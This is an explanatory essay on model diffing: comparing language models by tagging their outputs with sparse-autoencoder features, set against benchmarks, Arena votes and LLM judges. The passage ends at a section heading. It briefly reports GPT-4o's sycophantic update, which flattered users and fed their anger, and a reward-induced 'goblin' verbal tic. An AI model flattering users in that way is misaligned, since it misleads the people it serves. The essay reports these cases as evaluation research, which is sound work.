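# Comparing language models by running sparse autoencoders over the text they write

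## Ways of comparing language models, and what a sparse autoencoder is

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that writes text, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. People who build or buy these models need to know how one differs from another, or how this month's version differs from last month's. One way to find out is to use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, much simpler neural network that can tag any piece of text with thousands of properties at once, such as a mention of dogs or an academic tone. They can collect a large sample of answers from two models, tag them all, and count how often each property appears in each model's answers. This gives them a list of candidate differences. This kind of search, in which they look for differences between models without knowing in advance what to look for, is called model diffing.

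### What a benchmark leaves out

The standard tool for comparing models is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Some benchmarks test what a model can do, such as solving equations, and others test how it tends to behave. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) criticizes both kinds for detecting only what their designers built them to measure.

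OpenAI has published two accounts of problems that its testing missed. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and the new version turned out to be sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts and fed their anger. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the offline tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that it "felt" slightly off, but none of the launch evaluations tracked sycophancy. OpenAI relied on the good test results and released the update, then began withdrawing it three days later.

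The other case is more instructive for model diffing. After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175%, a change that no test score revealed. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a training reward for a "Nerdy" personality, which happened to give higher scores to metaphors with creatures in them. That personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its uses of "goblin", and the habit spread to answers outside it. OpenAI measured the first rise because a safety researcher had seen the word a few times and asked for it to be included in a check of verbal tics. The hard part of such a check is thinking of which word to count, and a benchmark doesn't help with that.

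### Asking people, and asking models

One way around the problem is to let people judge answers by whatever standard they like. Chatbot Arena, which Chiang, Zheng and colleagues describe in *Chatbot Arena* (2024), is a public website where a visitor types a prompt, receives answers from two anonymous models, and votes for either answer, a tie or "both are bad". The site shows the models' names only after the vote. It had collected 240,000 votes by early 2024, and Arena's June 2026 post *$100M in eight months* reports a total above 82 million. Chiang and colleagues found that visitors' votes agreed well with those of expert raters.

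Such votes are more reliable for comparing models than for grading them. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million votes on pairs of models whose versions never changed. The share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In fourteen pairs with plenty of votes in both 2023 and 2024, it rose from 15.5% to 23.3%, and individual voters also became more likely to vote this way. Yet the stronger model's share of the decisive votes did not change in 2024. Chen and colleagues explain this with a simple model in which a voter perceives two answers of quality $q_a$ and $q_b$ and rejects both when $\max(q_a, q_b) < r$, where $r$ is the voter's standard. If $r$ rises, voters reject both answers more often, but the order of $q_a$ and $q_b$ stays the same. Comparisons between two models should therefore use votes on their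 answers side by side in the same period, not grades from different years.

Votes have a worse defect for finding unexpected differences, because they don't record the voter's reasons. Someone may prefer an answer because it is accurate, funny or uses bold type, so even a million votes produce only a ranking, without describing how the models differ.

People are also slow and expensive, so LLM judges now do much of the evaluation. An LLM judge is a language model that reads one or two answers and reports which is better, or whether a stated property is present. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recounts an early, much-cited test in which GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. The test comes from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), which also named the standard faults of LLM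 judges: position bias (favoring whichever answer comes first, or second), verbosity bias (favoring long answers whatever their quality), and self-enhancement bias (favoring the judge's own answers), though the 2023 data were too thin to establish whether self-enhancement bias exists.

Raw agreement flatters a judge, because two judges can agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

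Here $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance. Two judges who each say "yes" to a random 90% of texts will agree 82% of the time, but their kappa is zero. *Reliability without Validity* (2026), a test of 21 LLM judges over 541,000 judgments, found that raw agreement exceeded chance-corrected agreement by 33 to 41 percentage points for every judge. It also found that judges that give the same verdict when asked again often have a severe position bias. A judge that always picks the first answer, for example, is perfectly consistent. LLM judges may also apply a word differently than people do. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), LLM judges' ratings of verbosity correlated with raw length at 0.87, while human ratings correlated with it at 0.44.

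Arena has since moved away from general-purpose judges for its stopgap scores. In July 2026 it introduced a model trained on its past votes, which predicts human preferences 8–10% more accurately than LLM judges such as GPT-5. The model gives each answer a single number, which still doesn't explain why people prefer one answer to another.

### Descriptions written by a language model

In 2024 two groups tried having a language model write down the reasons. In *Report Cards*, Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet read a model's answers a few at a time, draft a summary of its strengths and weaknesses on a topic, and merge each draft into the last. They tested the cards by giving another LLM two cards and two sets of answers to match up. On school and college subjects, the LLM was right 62% to 75% of the time, only slightly better than a rule of assigning the better answers to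 the stronger model. On questions about AI risk, it matched more accurately when given a few sample answers instead of the cards (90% and 95% against 74% and 80%), apparently because models have telltale phrases that the cards are designed to leave out.

*VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) studies such telltale traits. It defines a "vibe" as an axis along which two texts differ in a way people can perceive, for instance from formal to friendly. Results from Chatbot Arena prompted the paper's main experiment. Voters there liked Meta's Llama-3-70b about as much as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, although those two models beat it on traditional benchmarks.

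VibeCheck finds its axes in a loop. GPT-4o reads 20 prompts with both models' answers, typically five at a time, and proposes axes, each with a description of its low end and its high end. After near-duplicates are merged, two other models, GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3-70b, judge every pair of answers on each remaining axis. The score $\nu$ is 1 if model A's answer ranks higher on the axis, −1 if model B's does, and 0 if they are level or the axis does not apply. To guard against position bias, each judge sees each pair in both orders, and a verdict that depends on the order counts as 0. VibeCheck then averages the two judges' scores and rounds the result.

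An axis survives if the judges agree on it with a kappa of at least 0.2, which is a low bar, and if it separates the models. The measure of separation is the mean score over the set $D$ of prompts $p$ with answers $o_A$ and $o_B$:

$$\text{sep}(\nu) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{p \in D} \nu(p, o_A, o_B)$$

The cut-off is 0.05, so an axis can pass when one model scores higher than the other in only five more pairs out of every hundred. Two simple classifiers then use the scores on the axes that pass. One predicts which model wrote which answer, and the other predicts which answer the voter preferred. The LLM is then shown the pairs that the first classifier got wrong and asked for new axes. Dunlap and colleagues found that after three to five rounds, new axes no longer significantly reduce the first classifier's errors.

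On the Arena data, VibeCheck's traits predicted which model wrote an answer with 80% accuracy and which answer voters preferred with 61%, where chance is 50% for both. Llama came out as friendlier and funnier than its rivals, and used more examples, bold and italics. It also used "I", "we" and "you" three times as often and commented much less on ethics. Voters tended to prefer answers with more humour and emphasis and less comment on ethics, which may explain some of Llama's popularity. However, answers with humour and expressive emotion tended to win on writing prompts but lose on scientific and technical ones.

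To test how much reading the answers added, Dunlap and colleagues had GPT-4o, without seeing any answers, list ten common ways in which models differ. With this list, they identified which model wrote an answer 72.10% of the time and predicted which answer people preferred 61.11% of the time. Reading the answers therefore helped to tell the models apart, but did not measurably improve predictions of what people prefer.

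The results from the other applications support the same conclusion. Dunlap and colleagues had no human votes for these, so they used preferences from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The last column below gives the score of a rule that always picks the more popular model.

| Task | Models | Author identified | Preference predicted | Always bet on the favourite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena chat | Llama-3-70b v. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus | 80% | 61% | 50% |
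| News summaries | Command X v. TNLG v2 | 71.29% | 61.42% | 71.12% |
| Mathematics | GPT-4o v. Llama-3-405b | 97.09% | 72.79% | 76% |
| Image captions | GPT-4V v. Gemini 1.5 Flash | 99.13% | 89.02% | 80% |

The traits predict preference less well than the crude bet does on summaries and mathematics. The comparison slightly favors the bet, because the classifier has to work out which model is which, but in mathematics it can do that almost perfectly. Only the captions give clear evidence that the traits capture what judges responded to beyond which model wrote the text. VibeCheck looks much stronger as a way of describing how models differ. In mathematics, for example, it found that Llama-3-405b puts its steps under headings and explains too much, while GPT-4o uses more notation.

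Dunlap and colleagues also compared VibeCheck's findings with people's. In an earlier study, 200 annotators had compared human answers with ChatGPT's and arrived at ten observations. VibeCheck recovered most of them, including ChatGPT's formality and its lack of personal anecdote. It missed that ChatGPT sometimes makes facts up and that it keeps to the literal question more than people do. Dunlap and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o is poor at spotting weaknesses it shares. The judges also make mistakes. When Llama wrongly said that a sideways parabola opens downwards, GPT-4o-mini rated that answer the more accurate of the two. Repeated runs can produce different traits, and validation takes many model calls because every judge has to read every pair again for each trait.

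*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which Dunlap co-authored, builds on this work. It cites VibeCheck and Report Cards as forerunners and tests its SAE against LLM-only methods modelled on VibeCheck. Its proposed method removes the step in which a language model reads the texts to find differences.

### Tokens, activations and features

An LLM splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. The activations encode what the network has computed so far about that token in its context, including topic, tone and grammar. The numbers aren't labeled, so a person can't identify the tone just by looking at them.

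A sparse autoencoder rewrites the list in a more legible form. Take the activation on one token as a vector $x$ with $d_{\text{model}}$ entries. The first half of the SAE, the encoder, turns it into a longer vector $a$ with $d_{\text{SAE}}$ entries:

$$a = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

The second half, the decoder, tries to recover the original from it:

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,a + b_{\text{dec}}$$

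$W_{\text{enc}}$ and $W_{\text{dec}}$ are matrices, and $b_{\text{enc}}$ and $b_{\text{dec}}$ are vectors. Training adjusts all of them to bring $\hat{x}$ as close to $x$ as possible. In its simplest form, the function $\sigma$ replaces negative numbers with zero.

On its own this would be pointless. Since $a$ has more room than $x$, the network could just copy the information across in some arbitrary scrambled form. Sparsity prevents that. Training also pushes most entries of $a$ to zero, commonly by minimising

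$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |a_i|$$

where $\lambda$ sets the price of each bit of activity. (Some SAEs instead keep only the largest entries and discard the rest.) The decoder must now rebuild every activation from a handful of columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$, as if writing each one with a few words from a large dictionary. A dictionary entry earns its place under this constraint if it stands for something that recurs across many texts, and in practice the entries do tend to line up with things that people recognise.

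Each entry is called a feature, or in some papers a "latent". In a toy example from Jiang and colleagues, feature 42 is active on text about dogs and inactive elsewhere. The SAE supplies only the number 42. An LLM writes the feature label, "mentions of dogs", after seeing examples where the feature is active and examples where it is not. Jiang and colleagues use an SAE with 65,536 features, of which only about 121 are active on an average token. The training objective does not require features to be meaningful, so some are hard to interpret and some labels are wrong.

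### A model's own activations, or a reader's

Researchers first used SAEs to study the model whose activations they were decomposing, and model diffing can work that way too. In *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025) ask whether such methods could have stopped OpenAI's release of a sycophantic model. They compared the activations of Google's small Gemma 2 model before and after its training as a chat assistant, partly with a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that learns one dictionary for two models. One feature specific to the chat version responded strongly to a sentence placing the Eiffel Tower in Texas and not at all to one placing it in Paris. This approach requires access to the insides of both models, which only the developer has for most commercial models.

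Jiang and colleagues instead pass finished answers through a separate model, the reader model, and use the reader's SAE to tag them. Their reader is Llama 3.3 70B, which they run on answers from Grok-4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5. Because the reader need not have written the text, the method works on models that outsiders can reach only through an API, the interface through which a company accepts prompts and returns answers. It would work equally well on saved answers from a model that no longer exists.

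The tags therefore describe the text, not the model that wrote it. If a feature for hedging activates, the answer probably hedges, but the tags don't show whether the model that wrote it has such a feature internally. They also miss anything about the model that doesn't appear in the text. Kempf and colleagues stress that this limit applies to every method that uses only outputs. If a model has picked up a hidden assumption about its users and the collected answers never show it, tagging them won't reveal it.

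## How the comparison works, step by step

Jiang and colleagues first give the same prompts to every model they want to compare. For their largest comparison, they took 1,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena conversations and collected answers from ten models, including Grok-4, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and DeepSeek R1. The prompts have to be the same because an answer's topic comes mostly from its prompt. Otherwise, a model given more questions about cooking would appear more inclined to write about food.

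### Tagging the answers

Each answer then goes through the reader model, Llama 3.3 70B. The interpretability company Goodfire had already trained an SAE on activations from layer 50 of this model, using a large collection of conversations between people and chatbots. Goodfire released the SAE, so anyone can run the comparison without training their own.

The SAE has 65,536 features, of which 61,521 have labels. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the rest may lack labels because Goodfire removed many features for harmful content. If so, this SAE may be weak at showing that one model writes more harmful text than another, which is one of the differences a safety tester would most want to find.

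The next step, max-pooling, reduces each feature's activations over a whole answer to one number, the highest on any token. The feature's tag is on if that number is above zero and off otherwise, so an answer of any length becomes a list of 65,536 on-or-off tags. The tags don't show where in the answer a feature fired, how often or how strongly.

### Counting and subtracting

The feature frequency of feature $i$ for model $M$ is the share of the model's answers in which the tag is on:

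$$f_i(M) = \frac{\text{answers by } M \text{ with feature } i \text{ on}}{\text{all answers by } M}$$

To compare two models, Jiang and colleagues subtract one frequency from the other for every feature and sort the results. To compare a target model $T$ with several others, they subtract the highest frequency found among the others:

$$\Delta_i = f_i(T) - \max_{M \neq T} f_i(M)$$

Under this strict rule, a feature that is on in 40% of the target's answers, 35% of one rival's and 5% of every other model's has a gap of only 5 points. The rule is good at finding what is unique to the target, but it misses habits that the target shares with even one other model.

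Jiang and colleagues tested the subtraction on known differences. They compared film descriptions from one genre with those from other genres, and answers in a set tone, such as casual or sarcastic, with ordinary answers. GPT-5 then scored how well the labels of the top five features matched the known genre or tone, giving 1 for a match, 0.5 for something related and 0 for neither. The average was 0.75 for genres and 0.80 for tones. When GPT-5 instead read both sets of texts and described the main difference directly, its descriptions scored 0.90 for genres and 0.78 for tones, so the SAE has no clear advantage for differences this obvious.

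One of the half-marks seems harsh. The instruction behind the "organized" tone was to lay out each answer as a list of questions with short replies, and a top feature for that tone was labeled "Q/A transition points in educational content". The feature had responded to exactly what changed, but the label sounds only loosely related to "organized", so a grader would have had to look at the texts to see the match.

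### From features to sentences

Next, an LLM (usually Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash) reads the texts. Goodfire's labels describe where a feature fires in chat conversations generally, but something narrower may trigger it in the answers being compared. The labels also overlap a great deal, with 537 features sharing the label "Offensive request from the user".

Jiang and colleagues keep up to 200 features with the largest gaps, excluding any with a gap of 0.03 (3 percentage points) or less. For each feature, they give the LLM ten texts in which the feature fires, with the firing tokens marked, and ten in which it doesn't. They tell the LLM to consider the words before the marked tokens too, because a feature often responds to a pattern that is only complete at the marked word. The LLM then writes a new label and a one-sentence description.

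Next, an LLM merges the features into at most ten hypotheses. For each feature, it receives the new description, the size of the gap, one text where the feature fires and one where it doesn't. It also receives the question "What are the most significant, interesting differences?" Its instructions are to ignore any feature whose description doesn't fit the marked tokens. Each hypothesis must start with "This response", describe a single answer and not name the models, so that it can be checked against any answer without knowing which model wrote it.

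The LLM takes up to 200 measured gaps, decides which are interesting, and writes at most ten sentences. It may leave out a large gap in a dull feature, or an important gap that it doesn't recognize.

Finally, an LLM judge checks each hypothesis against every answer, one pair at a time. The judge writes a few sentences of reasoning and then replies yes or no, with instructions to reply no if unsure. Testing ten hypotheses on 1,000 answers from each of ten models takes 100,000 verdicts. The verified difference is the target model's share of yes verdicts minus the other model's share, or minus the highest share among the other models if there are several. Jiang and colleagues call a hypothesis valid if this difference exceeds one percentage point.

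That is a low bar. Suppose two models both show some trait in about 10% of their answers. With 1,000 answers from each, luck alone will typically separate their measured rates by more than a point, since the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.1 \times 0.9}{1000}} \approx 0.013$$

A verified difference of 20 or 40 points is too large to be noise, but one of 1.2 points could easily be noise. The judge also tests each hypothesis on the same answers that suggested it, so a difference that appeared in those answers by chance can still pass the check.

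Kempf and colleagues adapted the procedure for their own comparison. They set aside 500 fresh prompts for a second check and changed the judge's task. Their judge receives the prompt and both models' answers, in random order, and picks the answer that shows the trait more strongly, or neither. It must apply four tie-breaking rules before it can choose "neither", so it leans towards finding a difference, whereas the original judge leans towards "no". The new task lets Kempf and colleagues score separately how often a trait appears and how often the hypothesis names the right model.

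### A worked example

Everything in this example is invented. Models A and B each answer the same 1,000 prompts. One of A's answers ends with "but ask a pharmacist first". On those words, feature 1201 has activations of 0, 1.2, 0, 3.4 and 0.7, and it is zero on the rest of the answer. The maximum is 3.4, so the tag for feature 1201 is on. After every answer has gone through the reader model, the counts for three of the features look like this:

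| Feature | Original label | A's answers | B's answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1201 | Suggestions to see a professional | 212 | 95 | 11.7 points |
| 8840 | Statements about the assistant's limits | 180 | 120 | 6.0 points |
| 30412 | The word "however" | 301 | 283 | 1.8 points |

Feature 30412 drops out because its gap is below 3 points. The LLM looks at ten texts where feature 8840 fires and finds "I'm not a doctor" and "I'm not a lawyer" in most of them, so it changes the label to "disclaims professional expertise". It then merges the two remaining features into one hypothesis: "This response tells the reader to consult a qualified professional, or points out that it cannot replace one."

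The judge reads all 2,000 answers and replies yes for 168 of A's and 101 of B's. The verified difference is 16.8% − 10.1% = 6.7 points, so the hypothesis is valid. This difference is smaller than the 11.7-point gap in feature 1201 partly because that feature also fired on phrases such as "ask your teacher", which the judge did not count.

### Why long answers seem to have more of everything

The counting has a serious weakness, which is that a long answer gives every feature more chances to fire. Suppose that a feature fires on any given token with probability $p$, independently of the other tokens. The chance that it tags an answer of $n$ tokens is

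$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

With $p = 0.001$, the feature tags about 9.5% of 100-token answers and 39% of 500-token answers. If two models differed only in these answer lengths, the gap between them would be about 30 points, ten times the cut-off. Even if one model averaged 300 tokens and the other about 342, the gap for this feature would pass the 3-point cut-off.

The effect is strongest for features that are neither very common nor very rare. A feature that fires on one token in twenty tags nearly all answers of either length, and one that fires on one token in 100,000 tags only 0.1% of the short answers and 0.5% of the long ones. The effect is strong at a rate of 0.001, which is a typical rate. About 121 features are active on an average token, so the mean rate per feature is about 0.0018.

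Real features don't fire independently on each token, which reduces the problem. A feature for tables fires dozens of times in an answer with a table and never in one without, so its frequency depends less on length than the formula implies. Counting an answer only if the feature fires on more than one token would also help. Jiang and colleagues give this rule in their main text, but in their appendix one token is enough. Under the two-token rule, the feature with $p = 0.001$ would tag 0.5% of the 100-token answers and 9% of the 500-token answers. This gap of 8.5 percentage points is smaller but still well above the cut-off.

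Answer lengths can differ greatly between models. One of the models that Kempf and colleagues tested had been fine-tuned on bad financial advice, and its answers averaged 68.1 tokens, against 495.8 for the original model. At those lengths, a feature that fires on each token with probability $p = 0.001$ would tag 6.6% of the fine-tuned model's answers and 39% of the original's. The method that used an LLM to read the answers reported that the fine-tuned model wrote much less, but the SAE method did not. This is probably because features describe what is happening around a token, so a difference in length shows up as many small differences in other properties.

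Most of the later steps don't correct for differences in answer length. Relabeling and merging, for example, only turn features into sentences. Comparing the target with the rival that has the highest frequency gives partial protection, because a wordy target has to beat rivals that may be just as wordy. But the wordiest model still has an advantage, and the comparison may miss a terse model's real habits because its rivals' frequencies are inflated.

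The judge removes some of the false differences. If a feature fires on stray tokens unrelated to its label, the judge will answer no for both models and the difference will disappear. But longer answers do contain more caveats, examples and headings, so the judge will correctly answer yes for those features, and differences caused by length will remain.

Suppose A's answers in the invented example average 400 tokens and B's average 200. If B wrote twice as much at the same rate per token, feature 1201 would tag $1 - 0.905^2 = 18.1\%$ of its answers instead of 9.5%, closing most of the gap with A's 21.2%. The judge's figure for B would rise from 10.1% to 19.2%, above A's 16.8%, reversing the verified hypothesis. This calculation probably overcorrects for length, since a model tends to recommend a doctor once per answer, however long the answer is. A company that wants to know what its customers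 will read can still use the original 6.7-point gap between the judge's figures, but that gap is poor evidence that A is the more cautious model.

Researchers who use SAE features for other purposes have ways of allowing for length. Clavié, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Terms*, use them to search documents and borrow a correction from BM25, a standard formula for ranking search results. If a feature has total weight $f$ in a document of length $|D|$, and the average document has length $\overline{|D|}$, the feature's contribution to the score is proportional to

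$$\frac{f\,(k_1 + 1)}{f + k_1\left(1 - b + b\,\dfrac{|D|}{\overline{|D|}}\right)}$$

The constant $k_1$ controls how quickly repeated firing stops adding to the score, and $b$ controls how much the score adjusts for document length. The score doesn't adjust for length when $b = 0$, and when $b = 1$, a document twice as long as average needs twice the weight to get the same score.

A regression can do a similar job for pairs of answers. Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026) used one in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* to find which features make LLM judges prefer one answer to another. Because features often correlate with answer length, they estimated each feature's effect while holding the difference in word count fixed. Even so, on questions from an academic advice forum, many of their features stood for wordiness and formality.

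Researchers can also find the suspect features in advance. *Feature-Level Insights into Artificial Text Detection with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) takes human-written texts from several domains, compares the longest tenth with the shortest tenth in each, and looks for features that are among the ten most different in every domain. Anyone comparing two models could run the same check on their reader model's SAE and be cautious about any features it flags. They should also count the tokens and repeat the comparison on answers of similar length.

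### Maximum or average

The procedure uses max-pooling to measure the greatest extent to which a property appears in a text, rather than its average presence. Max-pooling was also meant to make the description independent of the text's length, but the arithmetic above shows that it does not. The alternatives were not thoroughly investigated.

*Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026), which studies environmental, social and governance topics, gives the usual argument about pooling. Averaging activations across tokens dilutes a signal that appears on only a few of them, while taking the maximum preserves the signal but is more sensitive to a single outlier. Max-pooling worked best on the social and governance tasks, and using only the last token's activation worked best on the environmental task.

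This argument doesn't apply to the on/off tags, however. Activations are never negative, so the average over an answer is above zero exactly when the maximum is. With the cut-off at zero, either kind of pooling produces the same tags. The choice matters only to someone who raises the cut-off or keeps the activation strengths.

The share of tokens on which a feature fires doesn't rise just because the text is longer, so two models with the same habits would get the same average whether they wrote 100 tokens or 500. But a single important sentence barely affects the share, since one firing in a 500-token answer gives only 0.002. Adding up the activations keeps their strength and the evidence from repetition, but the total grows with length. Clavié and colleagues found that sums worked slightly but consistently better than maxima for search, probably because taking the maximum discards the weaker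 repeats.

In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) study how a model's play in the strategy game Diplomacy changes during training. They pool each feature in four ways: on or off, maximum, average and sum. Sums combined with a rank correlation produced the highest share of findings that held up in their tests, but they kept all four methods because different methods turned up different kinds of behavior. That seems sensible for an exploratory search, since producing a second list of candidates takes little extra work once the activations are saved.

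### The prompt and the length limit

Jiang and colleagues give the reader model only the answer. Kempf and colleagues object that the meaning of "Yes, you should do it" depends on whether the question was about helping a friend or hurting one. They therefore give the reader model the prompt and the answer together, but pool over the answer's tokens only, so the prompt's own words add no tags. The reader model processes text from left to right, so its activations on the answer still reflect the prompt.

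The change should matter most for behavior that depends on what the user asked, such as agreeing with a bad idea or missing the point of a question. It matters less for formatting, which looks the same with or without the prompt. In the original procedure, the judge also receives only the answer, so it would have difficulty confirming that a model complies with harmful requests, even if the tags correctly suggested it.

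Including the prompt also leaves fewer tokens for the answer. Goodfire's interface accepts at most 2,048 tokens, and Jiang and colleagues analyzed only texts below that length. The limit is high enough for ordinary chat, but it excludes long reports and records of a model working through a task. It could also bias a comparison if one model exceeds it more often than another, because that model's remaining texts would no longer be typical. Kempf and colleagues instead stopped every answer at 1,024 tokens, which treats the models equally but cuts off the ends of long answers, where models tend to offer further help.

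Games of Diplomacy run to about 50,000 tokens, so Yan and colleagues cut each record into windows of 1,024 tokens, with each window starting 512 tokens after the last. Every token after the first 512 therefore appears in a window with at least 512 tokens before it. The reader model also processes the messages from the game, but they keep only the activations on turns written by the model being studied. A single feature still can't capture a promise made in one window and broken forty windows later.

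### The choice of prompts

A comparison can find only the differences that its prompts bring out. Jiang and colleagues used general chat prompts for most of their comparisons and programming problems for one. Kempf and colleagues used 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. They warn that prompts like these reveal general habits but may miss differences that appear only in one field.

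The 3-point cut-off makes this worse. Suppose 20 prompts in 1,000 ask about medicines, and one model gives dangerous advice on all 20 while the other never does. The gap is only 2 points, so the feature is discarded before an LLM examines it. Lowering the cut-off would keep the feature, but also many chance differences. A tester who cares about medical advice would do better to collect 1,000 medical prompts, on which the same behavior would produce a gap of up to 100 points. The tester has to choose the topic in advance, but doesn't have to predict how the models will differ on it.

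## How accurate the feature labels are

A comparison of feature frequencies is only as good as its tags. A feature may fire on an answer that lacks the property in its label, or fail to fire on an answer that has it. Precision, the share of tagged texts that really have the property, falls when a feature makes the first mistake. Recall, the share of texts with the property that receive the tag, falls when it makes the second. The F1 score combines them:

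$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Suppose 100 answers contain an apology, and a feature labeled "apologies" fires on ten of them and on nothing else. Its precision is 1, but its recall is 0.1 and its F1 score is 0.18.

### Known tones and film genres

In the test on known differences, the SAE's labels scored about the same as GPT-5's own descriptions for tones, but lower for film genres. Jiang and colleagues give two accounts of how they made the tone set. In one, GPT-4o rewrites 500 Chatbot Arena answers in 13 tones. In the other, Gemini 2.5 Flash answers 500 prompts under instructions for 14 tones. The film descriptions came from IMDb.

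For the "casual" tone, the feature with the largest gap was labeled "Casual/cool slang and informal speech patterns", which clearly matched the tone and scored 1. The instruction for the "imaginative" tone asked for fantasy, science fiction and unusual solutions, but the top label was "Groups gathering to share stories and experiences, especially in atmospheric or mysterious contexts", which scored 0. A reader couldn't guess from that label what had changed, although such a feature might plausibly fire on a fantastical answer.

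The scoring was lenient. One worked example in GPT-5's instructions counts "sports" and "sports team recruiting new members" as a full match. Another counts the Korean language and "archaic and poetic diction" as related, which earns half a mark. GPT-5 also had to use the closest match if it received several items, so the SAE probably got credit for the best of its five labels. The GPT-5 baseline had only one sentence to name the difference, but still did clearly better on films. The test therefore shows that the top five labels usually include a good one, which is a much weaker result than showing that any one label is right.

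### Larger and smaller reader models

Jiang and colleagues also measured F1 scores directly, comparing the SAE for Llama 3.3 70B with one for Llama 3.1 8B. They took 1,000 texts from each of three sources: GPT-5's answers to chat prompts, biology abstracts, and the Pile, a large mixed collection of text. For each source, they sampled 100 features that fired in more than 10% of the texts. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge whether each text had the property each label described, and scored the tags against those judgments.

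When an LLM wrote new labels from the texts being tagged, the 70B reader had a higher median F1 score than the 8B reader on GPT-5's answers but did about as well on the other two sources. Both SAEs were trained on chatbot conversations, so the larger reader helped only with text like their training data. With Goodfire's original labels, the 70B SAE scored about the same on all three sources. Jiang and colleagues conclude that raising F1 scores further will require better SAEs rather than bigger readers. Chatbot answers are at least the kind of text on which the 70B reader works best. The sample contained only common features, so the results may not hold for rare ones.

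The method worked notably less well with a weaker reader model. Jiang and colleagues repeated the tone and film tests with SAEs of about 16,000 and 65,000 features on a version of the small Gemma 2 2B model without chat training. These SAEs recovered some of the known differences, and the wider one did better, probably because it had more labels to choose from. Jiang and colleagues also planted Croatian texts full of emojis in a larger collection. The 16,000-feature SAE missed the pattern, and none of its labels contained the word "Croatian" or "Slavic". The wider Gemma SAE has about as many features as Goodfire's, so width can't fully explain the weaker results. The model's size, family or lack of chat training may also matter.

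### Which traits the features capture

A search benchmark in the same paper shows which traits the features capture well. Jiang and colleagues wrote 30 to 50 trait descriptions for each of six collections of 10,000 texts, including chatbot answers. An LLM judged which texts had each trait, and a search method then had to rank those texts above the rest.

To search for texts that match a description, the SAE method finds features whose labels resemble the description, has an LLM pick and rank the relevant ones, and scores each text by a weighted sum of their activations. The strongest alternative uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. An LLM writes phrases that might appear in a matching text, and the search ranks texts by how close their embeddings are to those of the phrases.

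The score is average precision. For a set $R$ of relevant texts,

$$\text{AP} = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{k\,:\,d_k \in R} \text{precision among the top } k$$

where $d_k$ is the text in position $k$. If the only two relevant texts come first and fourth, the score is $(1 + 2/4)/2 = 0.75$. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores roughly the share of texts that are relevant.

The table lists the three traits in chatbot answers on which the SAE outperformed embeddings by the most and the three on which it underperformed them by the most.

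| Trait | Label of the top feature | SAE | Embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats itself or is stuck in a loop | Model is stuck in a repetitive output loop | 0.53 | 0.13 |
| Tells the story of someone's life | Biographical sequences listing major lifetime achievements and accolades | 0.62 | 0.21 |
| Mixes languages | Language switching points in multilingual conversations | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Asks the user questions | The assistant soliciting user opinion or input through questions | 0.16 | 0.50 |
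| Adopts a persona | The model attempting to establish or maintain a specific identity or role | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| Is brief | Instructions requesting brief or concise responses | 0.43 | 0.66 |

The repetition example shows that features are good at finding texts that have a problem, rather than texts that discuss one. Given a description of a model stuck in a loop, the SAE search returned French text that repeated "de la peur" over and over. A plain embedding search returned a text about a model's memory becoming corrupted.

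The SAE method picked out brevity as a topic instead of as a trait. The label of its top feature describes a request for a short answer. Such a feature should fire on words in the user's prompt, such as "in one sentence". A reply of "Paris" is brief but contains no such request. No single word shows that an answer is brief, either. The reader model processes text from left to right, so at the tenth word it can't determine whether the answer will end at the twentieth or the five-hundredth. Both problems help explain why the SAE method missed how short the answers were from the model fine-tuned on bad financial advice.

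The same confusion probably affects other traits. When searching the Pile for texts with angry or hostile language, the SAE relied most on a feature labeled "Aggressive or hostile actions being actively carried out". The SAE scored 0.18, against 0.46 for embeddings. A feature for hostile actions could fire on a calm account of a battle and miss a furious complaint about a late parcel.

The result for questions is more worrying because the search did badly even though the label sounds exactly right. The feature may respond to only some kinds of question, or it may often fire on something else, and a reader couldn't tell either from the label alone.

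The benchmark also tests features less strictly than a model comparison does, because it combines several of them for each trait. When Jiang and colleagues gave nearly all the weight to the best-matching feature, the search did poorly on every collection. They attribute this to labels that are too narrow and imprecise. In a model comparison, each feature has to pass the 3-point cut-off by itself before an LLM can merge it with others.

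### Features that fail to fire

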